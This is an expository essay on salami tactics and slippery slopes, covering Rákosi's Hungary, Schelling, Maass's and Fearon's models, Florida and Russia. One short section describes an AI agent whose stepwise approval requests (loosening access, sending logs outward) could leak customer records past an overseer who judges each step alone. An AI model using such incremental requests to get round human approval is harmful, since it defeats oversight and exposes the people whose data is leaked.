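# Salami Tactics and the Mechanics of Slippery Slopes

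## What salami tactics and slippery slopes are

Salami tactics are the repeated use of small steps to gain something at another party's expense without provoking the response that one large move would. On a slippery slope, one decision, acceptable in itself, significantly raises the chance of a later, unwelcome one. Strategists use the first term for a rival's gradual advances, which are usually deliberate, while lawyers, ethicists and politicians use the second, often for changes that nobody intended.

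"Salami tactics" and "slippery slope" describe much the same situation. One party proposes or takes a step that another party could refuse. The step looks acceptable, so the second party allows it, and then allows the ones that follow. Together the steps produce an outcome that the second party would have refused if asked for it all at once. For example, a town council that lets a café put two tables on the pavement, then six, then an awning and a fence, can end up giving away the pavement without ever voting to do so.

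### The Hungarian origin

The phrase "salami tactics" comes from Hungary after the Second World War. Mátyás Rákosi's Communists won 17% of the vote in November 1945, against 56% for the centre-right Smallholders' Party, yet they controlled the country by 1948. Rákosi (1952), in *How we took over Hungary*, explained to party members how they had done it. The Communists sat in a coalition with the Smallholders and pressed them to expel their "reactionary" members. In March 1946, after a demonstration of more than 40,000 workers, the Smallholders expelled 21 of their deputies. More expulsions followed, until the party began to fall apart. Rákosi called this "Salami Tactics" because the opposition inside the Smallholders' Party was cut off in slices.

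The same address describes how the Communists gauged the likely reaction to a demand, opened with a modest claim so that opponents would not mobilise, and then raised it. They asked for government control of the banks before they asked to nationalise the largest ones, and for the mines before the machine factories and foundries. The state took over industry in four or five phases over several years. The Communists also kept quiet about their final aim, discussing the dictatorship of the proletariat only at party meetings because even a theoretical discussion in public would have alarmed their coalition partners.

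In the English translation of the address, "salami tactics" refers only to the expulsions. Time's *Hungary* (1952), a magazine report on the published version, applied the phrase to the growing claims instead, which is the sense that lasted, and quoted Rákosi as "demanding a little more each day". Rákosi may not have coined the phrase. The historian Norman Stone thought it might have come from Zoltán Pfeiffer, an anti-communist politician whose party did not survive the takeover.

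Hungary is also poor evidence that small steps are enough by themselves. Soviet troops occupied the country, and Rákosi said Soviet support was the decisive condition. The Communists also controlled the State Security Authority from the day it was set up, rather than taking it over gradually, and refused to share its posts with anyone.

A stricter modern definition comes from the study of international conflict. Maass (2021), in *Salami Tactics*, reserves the term for limited faits accomplis that a state uses, or intends to use, repeatedly against a lasting rival. A fait accompli is a change made without the consent of the other party, who must then accept it or bear the burden of reversing it. The term describes the policy whatever its result, so a state that plans to take several slices but meets resistance after the first has still used salami tactics. Much of what Rákosi described would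 fall outside this definition, because the Communists made demands and their partners gave way under pressure. Ordinary usage covers both faits accomplis and concessions made under pressure.

### Slopes and arguments about slopes

The legal scholar Eugene Volokh (2003), in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, defines a slippery slope broadly, as any case where accepting A, which a person may find attractive, makes it materially more likely that other people will bring about B, which that person opposes. One of his main examples is gun registration (A) and gun confiscation (B). B does not have to be a larger version of A, and the move from A to B does not have to be gradual, since two decisions are enough.

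For a slippery slope to be real, A only has to make B more likely, so accepting A can still be worthwhile. Let *p* be the chance of B if people reject A, and *q* the chance of B if they accept it. Someone who gains *a* from A and would lose *b* from B should accept A as long as *a* is greater than (*q* − *p*) × *b*. If the gain from A is 10 and the loss from B is 100, A is worth accepting when it raises the chance of B from 5% to 12%, an added expected loss of 7, but not when it raises the chance to 20%, an added expected loss of 15. Volokh accepts that every first step carries some risk and that people often need to run that risk.

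By this definition, salami tactics and slippery slopes overlap, but either can occur without the other. Fifty small encroachments can ruin a defender even if none of them makes the next more likely, so salami tactics don't require a slippery slope. A slippery slope can also occur without salami tactics, as when a single law makes a harsher law cheap to enforce.

*The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent* (Rizzo and Whitman, 2003) distinguishes slippery slope arguments from slippery slope events. An argument predicts that accepting one decision will make a later, clearly unacceptable one (the "danger case") more likely, and describes the process that would connect them. An event is the slide itself. Confusing the two leads to bad inferences, because a persuasive argument can prevent the event it predicts. If people believe that legalising voluntary euthanasia would lead to involuntary euthanasia, they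 may keep both illegal, and then nobody observes a slide. Counting the predicted slides that never happened therefore makes slopes look rarer than they are. The opposite error is to see B follow A and conclude that A caused it. Volokh reports that confiscation followed gun registration in England, New York City and Australia, but he concedes that nobody can be sure registration helped bring it about.

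### Consent, planning, deciders and logic

The term "salami tactics" covers both steps that need the other side's permission and steps taken without it. When a step needs permission, inaction favours the side that would rather refuse. The Hungarian Communists' partners could in principle have rejected the demand for state supervision of the banks, and the banks would have stayed as they were. China did not ask before it built on the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea, and neither did Russia before it moved border fences in Georgia. After a fait accompli like these, inaction favours the side that acted because, as Maass explains, the other side has to either live with the new situation or start a confrontation to undo it.

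Salami tactics can be planned or improvised. Rákosi knew his goal, but Maass also allows for opportunists, who have broad ambitions and no planned sequence of steps. They take another slice because the last one went well. A slippery slope doesn't require anyone to intend the outcome. Rizzo and Whitman give the example of a price ceiling on a consumer good such as milk. Producers respond by cutting output. Consumers, facing a shortage, vote for ceilings on what producers pay for their inputs, and the controls reach the price of cows, though nobody set out to control it. So the absence of a plan doesn't guarantee that a series of steps will stop early.

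The number of people deciding also matters. Rizzo and Whitman use the word "microprocess" for a slide that one person could produce alone. In their example, Robinson Crusoe accepts that rest is good for him, reasons by analogy from each past choice to the next, and ends up lazy. A "macroprocess", such as the spread of price controls, needs many people reacting to one another. Crusoe can at least make himself a rule, but a voter who wants A without B cannot bind the other voters to stop at A.

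Finally, slippery slopes can be logical or causal. On a logical slope, the justification for A seems to cover B as well, so people who accepted A struggle to reject B consistently. On a causal slope, A changes costs, information or power in a way that favours B, whether or not anyone thinks the two are alike. Gun registration could work in both ways. It might persuade people that owning a gun is a privilege the government grants and may withdraw, and the police would also know whose houses to search. Volokh counts both kinds as slippery slopes. Rizzo and Whitman exclude purely causal slopes and study those that depend on people's justifications. They claim only that accepting one argument makes another easier to accept, not that the second strictly follows from the first.

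This is why a good distinction between A and B offers less protection than it seems to. Volokh wants people to ask whether other citizens, judges and legislators are likely to draw the line there, not just whether anyone could.

### Why not simply refuse B later?

The obvious reply to any slippery slope argument is that if A is good and B is bad, we should accept A now and refuse B when someone proposes it. Rizzo and Whitman divide this reply into three objections and answer each.

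The "automaton objection" is that slope arguments treat future decision-makers as machines that cannot help doing the wrong thing. Rizzo and Whitman answer that people's incentives can change even though they keep their free will. Once taxpayers pay for one another's health care, they have a stronger reason to regulate one another's habits, although nothing compels them to. Accepting one argument can also make it harder to reject a similar one. Their most important answer is that the people who accept A are often not the people who will decide on B. Volokh likewise says that a different "we" is involved.

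The "imputation objection" comes from economics. If A leads to B, a rational person counts the harm of B against A from the beginning, and A stops looking attractive. The slippery slope argument then adds nothing. Rizzo and Whitman reply that anyone who raises this objection concedes the argument's force. People overlook distant consequences or give them too little weight, and a slope argument is a way to point those consequences out. The person who decides on A may also enjoy the benefit while other people bear the harm of B.

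According to the "presentism objection", B looks bad only from today's point of view. If people choose B tomorrow, they will do so because it looks right to them then, and it is unclear why today's opinion should count for more. Rizzo and Whitman give two answers. First, A may create worse circumstances in which B is the best choice. Second, even when values change, people can still prefer one set of future values to another and restrict their own later choices in advance.

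I think that last answer is the weakest of the set, because it gives no way to tell corruption from learning. People who feared B may try A, find their fears groundless, and go on to B with good reason. The automaton objection applies when tomorrow's decision-makers will still think B is bad, while the presentism objection applies when they will have come to think it good.

Volokh describes a world in which the sceptics would be right. Its voters and legislators are fully rational, have unlimited time for political decisions, and have single-peaked preferences. A person with single-peaked preferences has one favourite position and likes the alternatives less the further they are from it, so even an extremist prefers the middle to the opposite extreme.

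Volokh gives the example of police cameras on street corners, where 30% of voters want no cameras, 40% want cameras without face recognition or archived tapes, and 30% want cameras with both. The moderates can join the enthusiasts and install plain cameras with 70% of the vote. When someone later proposes face recognition and archiving, the moderates join the opponents of cameras and defeat the proposal, again with 70%. Because these additions are as unpopular after the cameras are installed as they were before, it makes sense for the moderates to accept the cameras and refuse the additions later.

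Each mechanism that could make a slope slippery removes an assumption that holds in this world. People with limited time let small changes pass because examining them is not worth the trouble. People who are not fully rational may treat the existence of A as a sign that A, and things like it, are right. If preferences are not single-peaked, some people who opposed B when there was no A come to prefer B to A alone. The camera example also assumes that voting no has no downside and that A leaves the voters' power unchanged. Both assumptions may fail between armed rivals, so the strategist Thomas Schelling's account of commitments eroded by intrusions too small to fight over does not require anyone to be irrational.

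### Moving and fixed baselines

How a series ends also depends on what people compare each step with. People who use a moving baseline judge a step against the state the previous step left, while those who use a fixed baseline judge it against the original state or instruction.

Suppose a person accepts any step that takes at most 2% of what they have at that moment, and every step takes exactly 2%. After *n* steps, they have 0.98 to the power *n* of the original value left. That is about 82% after ten steps, slightly less than half after 35, and about 36% after 50. Under this rule they never have a reason to refuse, because it limits each step relative to what they have left but doesn't limit the total loss.

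If the same person instead tolerates a 2% loss from the original value, the first step uses up the whole allowance. They refuse the second, which would bring the total loss to 3.96%. Thinner slices do not help the other side. With steps of 0.1%, this person accepts 20 and refuses the 21st, having lost just under 2%. Against a moving baseline, thinner slices only slow the process.

A fixed baseline has drawbacks. Once the allowance is used up, the person must refuse even a small step that would be harmless by itself. They also have to remember the original state and keep a running total, and that state may no longer be worth defending when circumstances change. A moving baseline, which compares the next step with the present state, is normally the right way to choose, because past losses are gone whatever one does next. It goes wrong when the comparison leaves out how accepting this step affects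 later ones.

### An AI agent that has to ask

An AI agent that needs permission to act creates a similar situation. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running commands on a computer or sending messages. Its overseer is the person, group or system that approves or refuses those actions, and an approval prompt is the request that the agent shows the overseer before it acts. Someone who asks an agent to repair a company's website might approve, one after another, requests to read a configuration file, loosen an access setting and send an error log to an outside service. Each request looks like ordinary repair work. If the log contains customer records that the new setting made readable, the three approvals together have leaked them, whether or not the agent planned it.

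In some ways this overseer is better placed than a voter among millions or a state facing a rival. The agent asks before acting, so a refusal leaves things as they are, and the overseer may be the only one who decides. But if the prompt shows only the next action, the overseer may judge it against the current state of the work, a baseline that moves with each approved action.

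## Steps too small to be worth resisting

The simplest reason to let a small step pass is that stopping it would leave the defender worse off than allowing it. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence*, Schelling (1966) explained how a rival can exploit this. He was writing about the Cold War, when the United States had promised to defend many places abroad, some of which hardly seemed worth a war.

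### How small steps wear away a commitment

Schelling begins with a child whose parents have told him not to go in the water. He sits on the bank and puts his feet in, which does not yet count as being "in". When nobody objects he stands up, and no more of him is wet than before. He starts to wade at the same depth, then goes a little deeper, arguing that it averages out because he goes back and forth. Before long his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight.

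The parents never said how wet is too wet, and most commitments between states have similar gaps. Some governments leave the gap on purpose. President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, announced that the United States might or might not respond to an attack on Quemoy, an island held by Chinese Nationalist troops, depending on whether the attack looked like part of an assault on Formosa (Taiwan). More often, the gap exists because nobody could define every case in advance. Even careful contracts leave some doubt, and people who guard their rights jealously still overlook a minor breach because a lawsuit costs too much. Likewise, no country goes to war the first time a few drunken soldiers wander over its border. The commitment does not operate below some level of provocation, and usually neither side knows exactly where that level is.

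A rival can use this uncertainty by probing. It stops a convoy or flies over a border, ready to call the incident an accident or say an officer exceeded his orders. If the other side objects, the rival can withdraw without openly backing down, and its excuse also makes retaliation harder to justify. If nobody objects, it repeats or enlarges the trespass and can point to a precedent. If no sharp break separates minor trespasses from major ones, the rival can keep increasing them by amounts too small to set off a response.

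Schelling also explains why the defender can't deter every trespass by threatening a terrible punishment. The threat would have worked if the Soviet leaders had believed that the United States would start a nuclear war over any minor infraction, but they had no reason to believe it. A defender whose main weapon is far too large for the offence has to choose between an absurd response and none. A fait accompli also leaves the defender with what accident law calls the "last clear chance" to prevent a collision. Schelling argues that in strategy this is often the worse position.

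Pressure can also build without any new step. A blockade does little harm on the first day and not much more on the second, so a violent reply never seems justified on any single day. In June 1945, French troops were occupying the Aosta Valley in northern Italy against Allied plans, and had announced that they would treat any attempt to remove them as a hostile act. President Truman stopped issuing supplies to the French army until it withdrew. The army depended completely on those supplies, so it left. Truman had used slow pressure to reverse a French fait accompli, so gradual methods do not always favour the side that wants to change things.

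Schelling warned that "Salami tactics do not always work". The Soviet Union kept adding to its military presence in Cuba, apparently unaware that American tolerance had a limit, until the missile crisis of 1962. The Korean War may have begun as an incident that its planners hoped would be too small to provoke an American response. A rival who doesn't know where the threshold is takes some risk with every step, and the risk accumulates. If each step independently has a 3% chance of provoking a response, a series of 50 steps has a 78% chance of provoking one.

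Some evidence suggests that vague commitments attract salami tactics. Altman (2015), in *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, collected data on every seizure of land by fait accompli since 1918 and found that two-thirds targeted a geographical grey area, meaning either an ambiguous border or an island between two countries' main territories. This would be stronger evidence if we also knew how many of the places that states could have seized were grey areas. If most disputed territory is grey, about two-thirds of seizures might target grey areas even if vagueness did not attract them.

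### The defender's calculation

Whether to tolerate a step depends mostly on what will follow it. Suppose that each step costs the defender 1. Resisting costs 10, undoes the latest step and ends the series. If the defender tolerates a step, another follows with probability *q*, and the defender faces the same choice again. A defender who never resists can expect to lose 1 from the present step, *q* from a possible second, *q*² from a possible third, and so on:

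1 + *q* + *q*² + *q*³ + … = 1/(1 − *q*)

The total is 2 when *q* is 0.5, 5 when it is 0.8, 10 when it is 0.9 and 20 when it is 0.95. Resisting is therefore worthwhile only if *q* exceeds 0.9. A defender who sees an 80% chance of another step is right to let this one go, and is right to let the next one go too if the estimate is still 80%.

Close to the threshold, a small error in estimating *q* leads to a large loss. A defender who estimates *q* at 0.85 expects to lose less than 7 by tolerating. If *q* is actually 0.95, the expected loss is 20, twice what the defender would lose by resisting.

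Thinner slices raise the value of *q* above which resisting is worthwhile, but they also raise *q* itself, because a challenger who wants a certain total must take more of them. When a step costs only 0.1 and resisting still costs 10, resisting is worthwhile only if *q* exceeds 0.99. A challenger who wants 50 in all must take 50 steps of 1 or 500 of 0.1, and a defender who knew the total would resist at the start in either case. On these assumptions, slicing helps the challenger by concealing the total, and only because resisting costs the same whatever the size of the step. If a step one-tenth as large cost one-tenth as much to stop, the challenger would gain nothing by slicing.

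A defender can learn about *q* from the series itself. Suppose that nine challengers in ten are casual and continue after each tolerated step with probability 0.5, while one in ten is persistent and continues with probability 0.98, taking 50 steps on average. At the first step the defender cannot tell which kind it faces, and the overall chance of another step is about 55%, so it should wait. Each further step makes it more likely that the challenger is persistent. By the seventh, that probability has risen from 10% to about 86%, the chance of another step has passed 90%, and the defender should resist. The defender then loses 16 altogether against a persistent challenger, compared with 10 for resisting immediately and an average of 50 for never resisting. Waiting is still the better policy overall, because most challengers would have stopped early after taking very little.

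This only works if the defender keeps count of the steps. A defender who treats the seventh step as if it were the first will still put the chance that the challenger is persistent at 10%, and will go on tolerating steps indefinitely.

*When to Appease and When to Punish* (Levine and Ohanian, 2024) formally models the value of waiting. A challenger can make a small attack and may follow it with a larger one. The defender announces in advance how it will punish each attack, and loses something if it goes back on its word. Some challengers will make the small attack whatever the punishment and then try to stop, while the rest weigh the consequences. If punishment is equally burdensome for all defenders, punishing the small attack is never worthwhile, because some challengers stop on their own before the second stage and the defender avoids the burden of punishing them.

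The result is less simple when some defenders are strong, meaning they lose little by punishing an attack, and challengers cannot tell which ones. If a defender loses enough by going back on the announcement, strong and weak defenders alike let the small attack pass, so tolerating it reveals no weakness, and the threat to punish the larger attack deters every challenger who weighs the consequences. Under other conditions, strong defenders punish the small attack to prove their strength, weak ones do not, and challengers launch the larger attack against the weak ones. The familiar warning that tolerating a small attack invites a bigger one is therefore true only under some conditions.

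Levine and Ohanian use Turkey as their example of a challenger who stopped. It invaded Cyprus in July 1974, met almost no response, and in the next 49 years made no larger attack on the Greek part of the island or on Greece. Their treatment of Hitler and Putin is less convincing. They class both as challengers whom no threat could have deterred from the small attack. In the model, such a challenger makes the larger attack only because it tries to stop and fails, which is a strange description of Germany's invasion of Poland.

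Resisting one challenger may also leave a state less able to resist others. Treisman (2004) argues that a state with limited resources and many potential enemies can sometimes deter the others better by giving way to one of them, because fighting uses up resources it would need later. If even resolute states give way for this reason, observers have no reason to take a concession as a sign of weakness.

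### Maass's model

The calculation so far takes the challenger's behaviour as given, while Maass's *Salami Tactics* adds the challenger's decision. In his definition, each rival counts the other's gain as its own loss, and a fait accompli is limited enough to qualify if the challenger does not expect major retaliation.

The model has two stages. A state decides whether to make a fait accompli, and if it does, its rival decides whether to accept the result or retaliate, by force or by other means such as sanctions. Let *i* be the influence that changes hands, *f* the further losses that the rival fears if it gives way, *r* the cost of retaliating, and *v* the chance that retaliation reverses the change. The rival accepts when

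*r* > *v*(*i* + *f*)

The earlier example is a special case, with *i* = 1, *r* = 10, *v* = 1 and *f* equal to the expected loss from all later steps. If retaliation in that example had an even chance of succeeding, the defender should resist only when *q* exceeds 0.95.

A state that expects its rival to accept a fait accompli stands to gain *i*, plus the further gains *h* it hopes for, and to lose *c* in carrying it out. The slice is worth taking if *i* is greater than *c* − *h*, and the rival will tolerate it if *i* is less than *r*/*v* − *f*, where *f* is the rival's fear of later losses. With *c* = 3, *h* = 1, *r* = 10, *v* = 0.5 and *f* = 12, any slice between 2 and 8 meets both conditions. If *f* rises to 19, the upper limit falls to 1, so no slice meets both.

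Maass's five favourable conditions are the ways to widen that range. The rival would lose a lot by retaliating, retaliation is unlikely to reverse the change, the state loses little by carrying out the fait accompli, the rival has little fear of further losses, and the state expects further gains. The last two are in tension, since a state with large ambitions has to look as if it had small ones. It therefore has a reason to cite legal principles, promise to go no further and blame third parties.

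A state may also go ahead even when it expects retaliation, as long as its likely gains exceed the punishment and the rival will probably fail to reverse the change.

### The annexation of Florida

Spain owned Florida in 1810 and ceded it to the United States in a treaty of 1819. Maass uses the years between to illustrate all five conditions.

Spain would have suffered heavily if it had retaliated. A civil war from 1808 to 1813 had left it unprepared to fight, and rebels were winning in Buenos Aires, Venezuela and Chile. Spain held Florida with a handful of poorly defended forts. It hoped for help from the other European powers, but in October 1818 they agreed not to give it military aid. The US secretary of state, John Quincy Adams, knew how isolated Spain was. That December he startled the Spanish negotiator, Luis de Onís, by threatening to recognise the new Latin American republics.

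Spain also had little chance of reversing what the Americans did. In 1810 President James Madison sent an agent to encourage an uprising in West Florida. Rebels took the fort at Baton Rouge that September, and a month later Madison announced that the United States had annexed the district. Mobile surrendered to the Americans in April 1813. In the spring of 1818 General Andrew Jackson, who had orders to fight the Seminoles, seized every remaining Spanish fort except St Augustine. Adams warned Onís that unless they reached an agreement soon, Spain would have no part of Florida left to cede.

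All this required very little from the United States. Its only agent in West Florida was William Wykoff. In March 1812 another agent, George Mathews, seized the town of Fernandina and Amelia Island with 70 Georgians and nine Floridians. Jackson had more than 1,000 men, but the garrisons at St Marks and Pensacola surrendered without a fight.

American leaders tried to calm Spanish fears, often with the sort of denial Schelling describes. When Britain protested about Mathews, Madison disowned him but told the governor of Georgia not to make the rebels give the land back. President James Monroe rebuked Jackson firmly enough to persuade Onís that the general had acted on his own, and Adams then used Jackson's conquests to pressure Spain. The United States also offered a fixed boundary with Spanish Mexico, which became the Spanish negotiators' main demand.

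Madison told both of his agents to begin in West Florida and then move on to East Florida. In 1819 the United States gave up any claim to Texas. Six years later Adams told the American minister in Mexico to raise the possibility of moving the border, and under later presidents the country annexed everything from Texas to California.

The case is weakest on the rival's fear of further losses. Three successive presidents had openly wanted Florida, so the Spanish can hardly have thought that each seizure would be the last. They gave way because winning the territory back would have taken more than they could spare. In the model, a rival whose retaliation has almost no chance of success accepts the loss, however much it fears for the future. Spain therefore looks more like a weak empire losing land it could no longer hold than a capable defender lulled by small steps.

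### Georgia, Crimea and the invasion of 2022

Maass's other case is Russia, and here he treats a strong power, the United States, as the defender. In 2008 Russia detached Abkhazia and South Ossetia from Georgia in a five-day war, and its troops later occasionally moved the border fences outward at night. In 2014 soldiers in unmarked uniforms took over Crimea. Vladimir Putin described them as local self-defence groups and later admitted that Russian servicemen had been involved. American leaders ruled out a military response both times because neither territory seemed worth the risk of war with a nuclear power.

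The seizure of Crimea did bring sanctions, which Russia's prime minister estimated had cost more than $100 billion by the end of 2015. Maass thinks that Putin probably expected milder punishment and judged that the naval base at Sevastopol, a halt to Ukraine's progress towards NATO and popularity at home were worth it. This explanation is plausible, but nobody can measure how much Putin valued Crimea, so an analyst could just as easily have used the model to explain restraint by choosing different values.

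In February 2022, a few months after Maass's article appeared, Russia launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and the United States responded with a continuous supply of arms and aid. Inkstick Media's *Beneath the State*, a short commentary on Maass, concludes that the tactic has hard limits and that Russia had tried to take too much. The contrast with 2014 fits the idea that a large enough step provokes resistance, but it fits equally well the idea that Western governments had learned from Georgia and Crimea to expect more. We could have told the two explanations apart only if Russia had taken another small slice in 2022 instead of attempting a very large one.

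### How common is it, and how often does it succeed?

Two cases cannot show how common the tactic is. Maass cites a finding by Altman that since the First World War states have been about nine times as likely to gain territory by fait accompli as by coercive threat. The figure compares only successful gains, so it doesn't show which method succeeds more often; states may attempt faits accomplis far more often. It also counts each seizure whether or not the state intended to take more, so it doesn't measure how common salami tactics are. It may also undercount gains made by threat, because a private threat that a government quietly gives in to is easier to overlook than an occupied island.

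Altman has since extended the data in his book *Taking Territory*, which covers 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024, according to *Dan Altman* (2026), a notice of the book from Dartmouth College's Dickey Center. Large conquests have declined since 1945, but small seizures have continued, and the typical challenger now takes a small region and then tries to avoid a war. This pattern is what one would expect from Schelling's account. But Altman also found that miscalculated faits accomplis set off many of the wars since 1945, and that the motive was often national image, domestic politics or the ambitions of military officers. Seizures made for these reasons need not be part of a longer series.

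Maass chose Florida and Russia because they closely fitted his model. That is a reasonable way to find out whether leaders think as the model describes, and some clearly did. Adams, for instance, deliberately exploited Spain's isolation. But Maass did not look for states that met all five conditions and still held back, a comparison he leaves to later research. He also did not study any challenger whose first slice provoked a response that ended the series. Without such cases, nobody can say how much the five conditions raise the chance that a state will try salami tactics, or how often the attempt succeeds.

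### What this mechanism needs

Steps too small to be worth resisting can succeed only if resistance is difficult or dangerous even when the step is small. The challenger must be able to keep what it takes, so that the gains add up. The defender must either lack an acceptable way to reverse a step or believe that the series will probably end soon. The defender is most likely to keep believing this when the limit is vague, when the challenger can deny responsibility, and when the defender doesn't track the total. The challenger must also keep each step in a long series below the point at which the defender would resist, without knowing where that point is.

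Salami tactics can work even if the defender's attitudes stay the same and tolerating a step does not weaken it. In the example with *q*, the defender loses 10 by resisting at the first step and would still lose 10 by resisting at the fiftieth. In many real disputes, however, the thing conceded is a source of strength.

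## Concessions that weaken the next refusal

A state that gives up a mountain pass loses both the land and the best place to defend what remains. It is then weaker when it faces the next demand, and may give way again for that reason alone. The same can happen in business and politics. A firm that lets a rival take some of its customers is less able to survive a price war, and a party that accepts a new electoral system may have fewer seats with which to oppose the next change.

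Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, modeled what happens when both sides can foresee that each concession will weaken the defender's next refusal. In the model, the defender usually gives way a little at a time, instead of refusing the first demand or collapsing rapidly after a single concession. It does this even when it knows that it will end up with nothing.

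### How Fearon's model works

Two states divide a territory, and *x* is the challenger's share, from 0 to 1. In each period the challenger imposes a new division as a fait accompli, and the defender either accepts it or goes to war. The winner of a war takes everything, and the loser is eliminated. The challenger wins with probability *p*(*x*), which depends on its share in the previous period because it has not yet had time to turn its latest gain into military strength. The defender loses *c*₂ in any war, even one it wins.

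Finally, the discount factor δ measures how much the future matters. A benefit next period is worth δ times the same benefit now. If holding the whole territory for one period is worth 1, holding it forever is worth 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ), or 10 when δ is 0.9.

A defender that fights in period *t* expects its chance of winning times the value of the whole territory, minus the cost of the war:

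(1 − *p*(*x*ₜ₋₁))/(1 − δ) − *c*₂

If it yields instead, it keeps 1 − *x*ₜ for this period and faces the same choice in the next, with worse odds. That future is worth at least what fighting will bring next period, because the defender can always fight then. It is worth no more than that, because the challenger will again demand as much as the defender will bear. The largest demand that the defender accepts therefore satisfies

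(1 − *p*(*x*ₜ₋₁))/(1 − δ) − *c*₂ = (1 − *x*ₜ) + δ[(1 − *p*(*x*ₜ))/(1 − δ) − *c*₂]

The left side is the value of fighting now, and the right side is the value of one more period of peace followed by a war on worse terms. Fearon proved that if *p*(*x*) has no sudden jumps and the territory can be divided as finely as the challenger likes, the model has only one equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither side could do better by changing only its own. In that equilibrium, the challenger always demands exactly this amount, the defender always accepts, and war never breaks out.

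### A defender that starts with half

In the simplest case, a state's chance of winning equals its share of the territory, so *p*(*x*) = *x*. The right side of the condition then simplifies to (1 − *x*ₜ)/(1 − δ) − δ*c*₂, and rearranging gives

*x*ₜ = *x*ₜ₋₁ + *c*₂(1 − δ)²

The challenger takes a slice of the same size in every period. With *c*₂ = 2 and δ = 0.9, each slice is 2% of the territory. By yielding, the defender postpones war losses of 2 by one period. Losses of 2 next period count as only 1.8 today, so the delay is worth 0.2 to the defender. Keeping 2% of the territory for ever is also worth 0.2, so each slice is the largest the defender will give up to delay war by one period.

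Suppose the defender starts with half. Fighting immediately is worth 0.5 × 10 − 2 = 3. Giving up 2% leaves it with 0.48 now and a war worth 2.8 next period, for a total of 0.48 + 0.9 × 2.8 = 3, so it yields. If the challenger demanded 5%, the defender would fight, because yielding would be worth only 2.7. Yielding to a demand for 1% would be worth 3.1, so a threat to fight over it would be a bluff. Fearon concludes that no threat of war is believable when the stake is "a small enough piece of salami".

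By Fearon's formula, this defender has nothing left after 25 periods, and fighting would never have served it better. It would probably give up sooner, because each slice lowers the value of fighting by 0.2, from 3 at the start to zero after fifteen slices. The defender then still holds a fifth of the territory, but fighting for it is worth nothing, so the challenger can demand all of it in period 16.

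Keeping count of the steps protects a defender who is unsure how many will follow, but it doesn't help this defender, who already knows the total. The result depends on how heavily the defender discounts the future. When δ is 0.9, territory held 15 periods from now counts for about a fifth as much as territory held today. A government that discounts the future this heavily may accept a series of concessions that its successors would have wanted it to resist.

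Suppose instead that territory had no effect on power, so that the odds of war stayed even whatever the division. The challenger would take 20% at once and nothing afterwards, leaving the defender with 30% forever, which is again worth 3. When territory does affect power, the defender resists more stubbornly, and the challenger needs ten periods to take the same 20%, but then it keeps taking more. The defender loses the same amount in present value either way, but it survives only if territory has no effect on power.

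The slices become thinner as the future matters more. If δ rises from 0.9 to 0.95, each one shrinks from 2% of the territory to 0.5%. They become thicker as war becomes more harmful to the defender, who will then concede more to postpone it, and doubling *c*₂ doubles their size.

### When the steps stop

Whether the defender disappears depends on how much each piece of territory adds to military power. Fearon considers a version in which the two sides have equal odds of winning when they hold equal territory, and each extra percentage point of territory raises the challenger's chance by *b* percentage points. The case above has *b* = 1. The table shows what happens for three values of *b*, starting from an even split, with *c*₂ = 2 and δ = 0.9 as before.

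| *b* | First slice | Later slices | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.6% | Shrink | The challenger's share approaches 90% and stays there |
| 1 | 2.0% | Stay the same | The defender is gone in period 16 |
| 2 | 1.1% | Grow | The defender is gone in period 12 |

When territory adds little to power, a defender that loses territory keeps most of its ability to fight but has less and less to lose. In the first row, a defender with a tenth of the territory would still win a war 30% of the time, and it will give up no more. The challenger's stable share is ½ + *c*₂(1 − δ)/(1 − *b*), which is closer to half when war is less costly. If *c*₂ were 0.5 instead of 2, the challenger would stop at 60%.

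When territory adds a lot to power, every slice makes the next one easier to take. There is still a division at which nothing would change, but it is a tipping point, which lies at 30% when *b* = 2. A challenger that starts with 31% eventually takes everything, while one that starts with 29% has to make concessions itself, even though it alone sets the terms. Its concessions stop when it holds 20%, because that is too little for the other side to fight over.

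The size of the first slice is therefore a poor guide to how the series will end. The defender survives in only one of these examples, and in that one it loses more in the first period than in any of the others.

### Sudden jumps and promises of restraint

All this assumes that a small concession only slightly changes each side's chances of winning a war. A river, a line of forts or a height such as the Golan may be different, because whoever crosses it gains a large advantage at once. Suppose the challenger has reached the river and would rather fight than stop there. The defender can keep the peace only by giving up land on its own side of the river. Fearon shows that the defender may prefer to fight now, because losing even a small strip would make the next war far harder to win.

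Both sides would be better off if the challenger could take the strip and bind itself to ask for no more than it could have asked for before. It can't, because no court enforces promises between states, and once across the river it would benefit from using its new strength. In the gradual case with *p*(*x*) = *x*, a binding promise to stop at 20% would have left both states exactly as well off as the path of small slices. The inability to promise restraint leads to war only when a concession causes a large shift in power.

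How large the jump must be is disputed. In Fearon's model, a jump of any size can cause a war if the states are patient enough. Powell (2006) points out in *War as a Commitment Problem* that this is because the model treats war as a single fixed loss, which becomes trivial next to an endless future. If fighting instead permanently destroys a fraction *d* of the territory's value, the jump in the challenger's chance of winning has to be at least *d*/(1 − *d*). A war that destroyed a fifth of the value would require a jump of 25 percentage points. Powell's version seems closer to real wars, and it implies that ordinary hills and streams would rarely produce a large enough jump.

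A minimum slice size can have a similar effect to a jump. Suppose the disputed territory in the earlier example consists of 20 islands, each worth 5% of the total and impossible to share. The defender would fight rather than hand one over, since yielding is worth 2.7 and fighting is worth 3. The challenger has an even chance of winning but would also suffer from a war, so it leaves things as they are. If the challenger had been strong enough to prefer war to the present division, the same indivisible islands could have led to war.

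### How far the model applies

Fearon assumes complete information, so both states know the odds, the cost of war and how patient the other side is. He also leaves out allies and treats each state as a single decision-maker. The basic model has trouble explaining why small states sometimes fight much stronger ones when defeat looks almost certain, as Finland did against the Soviet Union in 1939. Fearon suggests several reasons, including concern for reputation, hope of outside help and leaders whose interests differ from their citizens'.

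The case in which the defender is eliminated slice by slice depends more on another assumption, that the challenger alone sets the division and the defender can refuse only by going to war. When *p*(*x*) = *x*, neither side would rather fight than keep the present division for ever, so the challenger gains only because the procedure gives it an advantage. Fearon conjectures that if both sides had to agree before anything changed, a division that neither would fight to overturn would last. By contrast, the findings about territory that adds much or little to power hold for almost any procedure that lets each side fight in every period, as long as the territory keeps moving in one direction.

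### What an acceptance reveals

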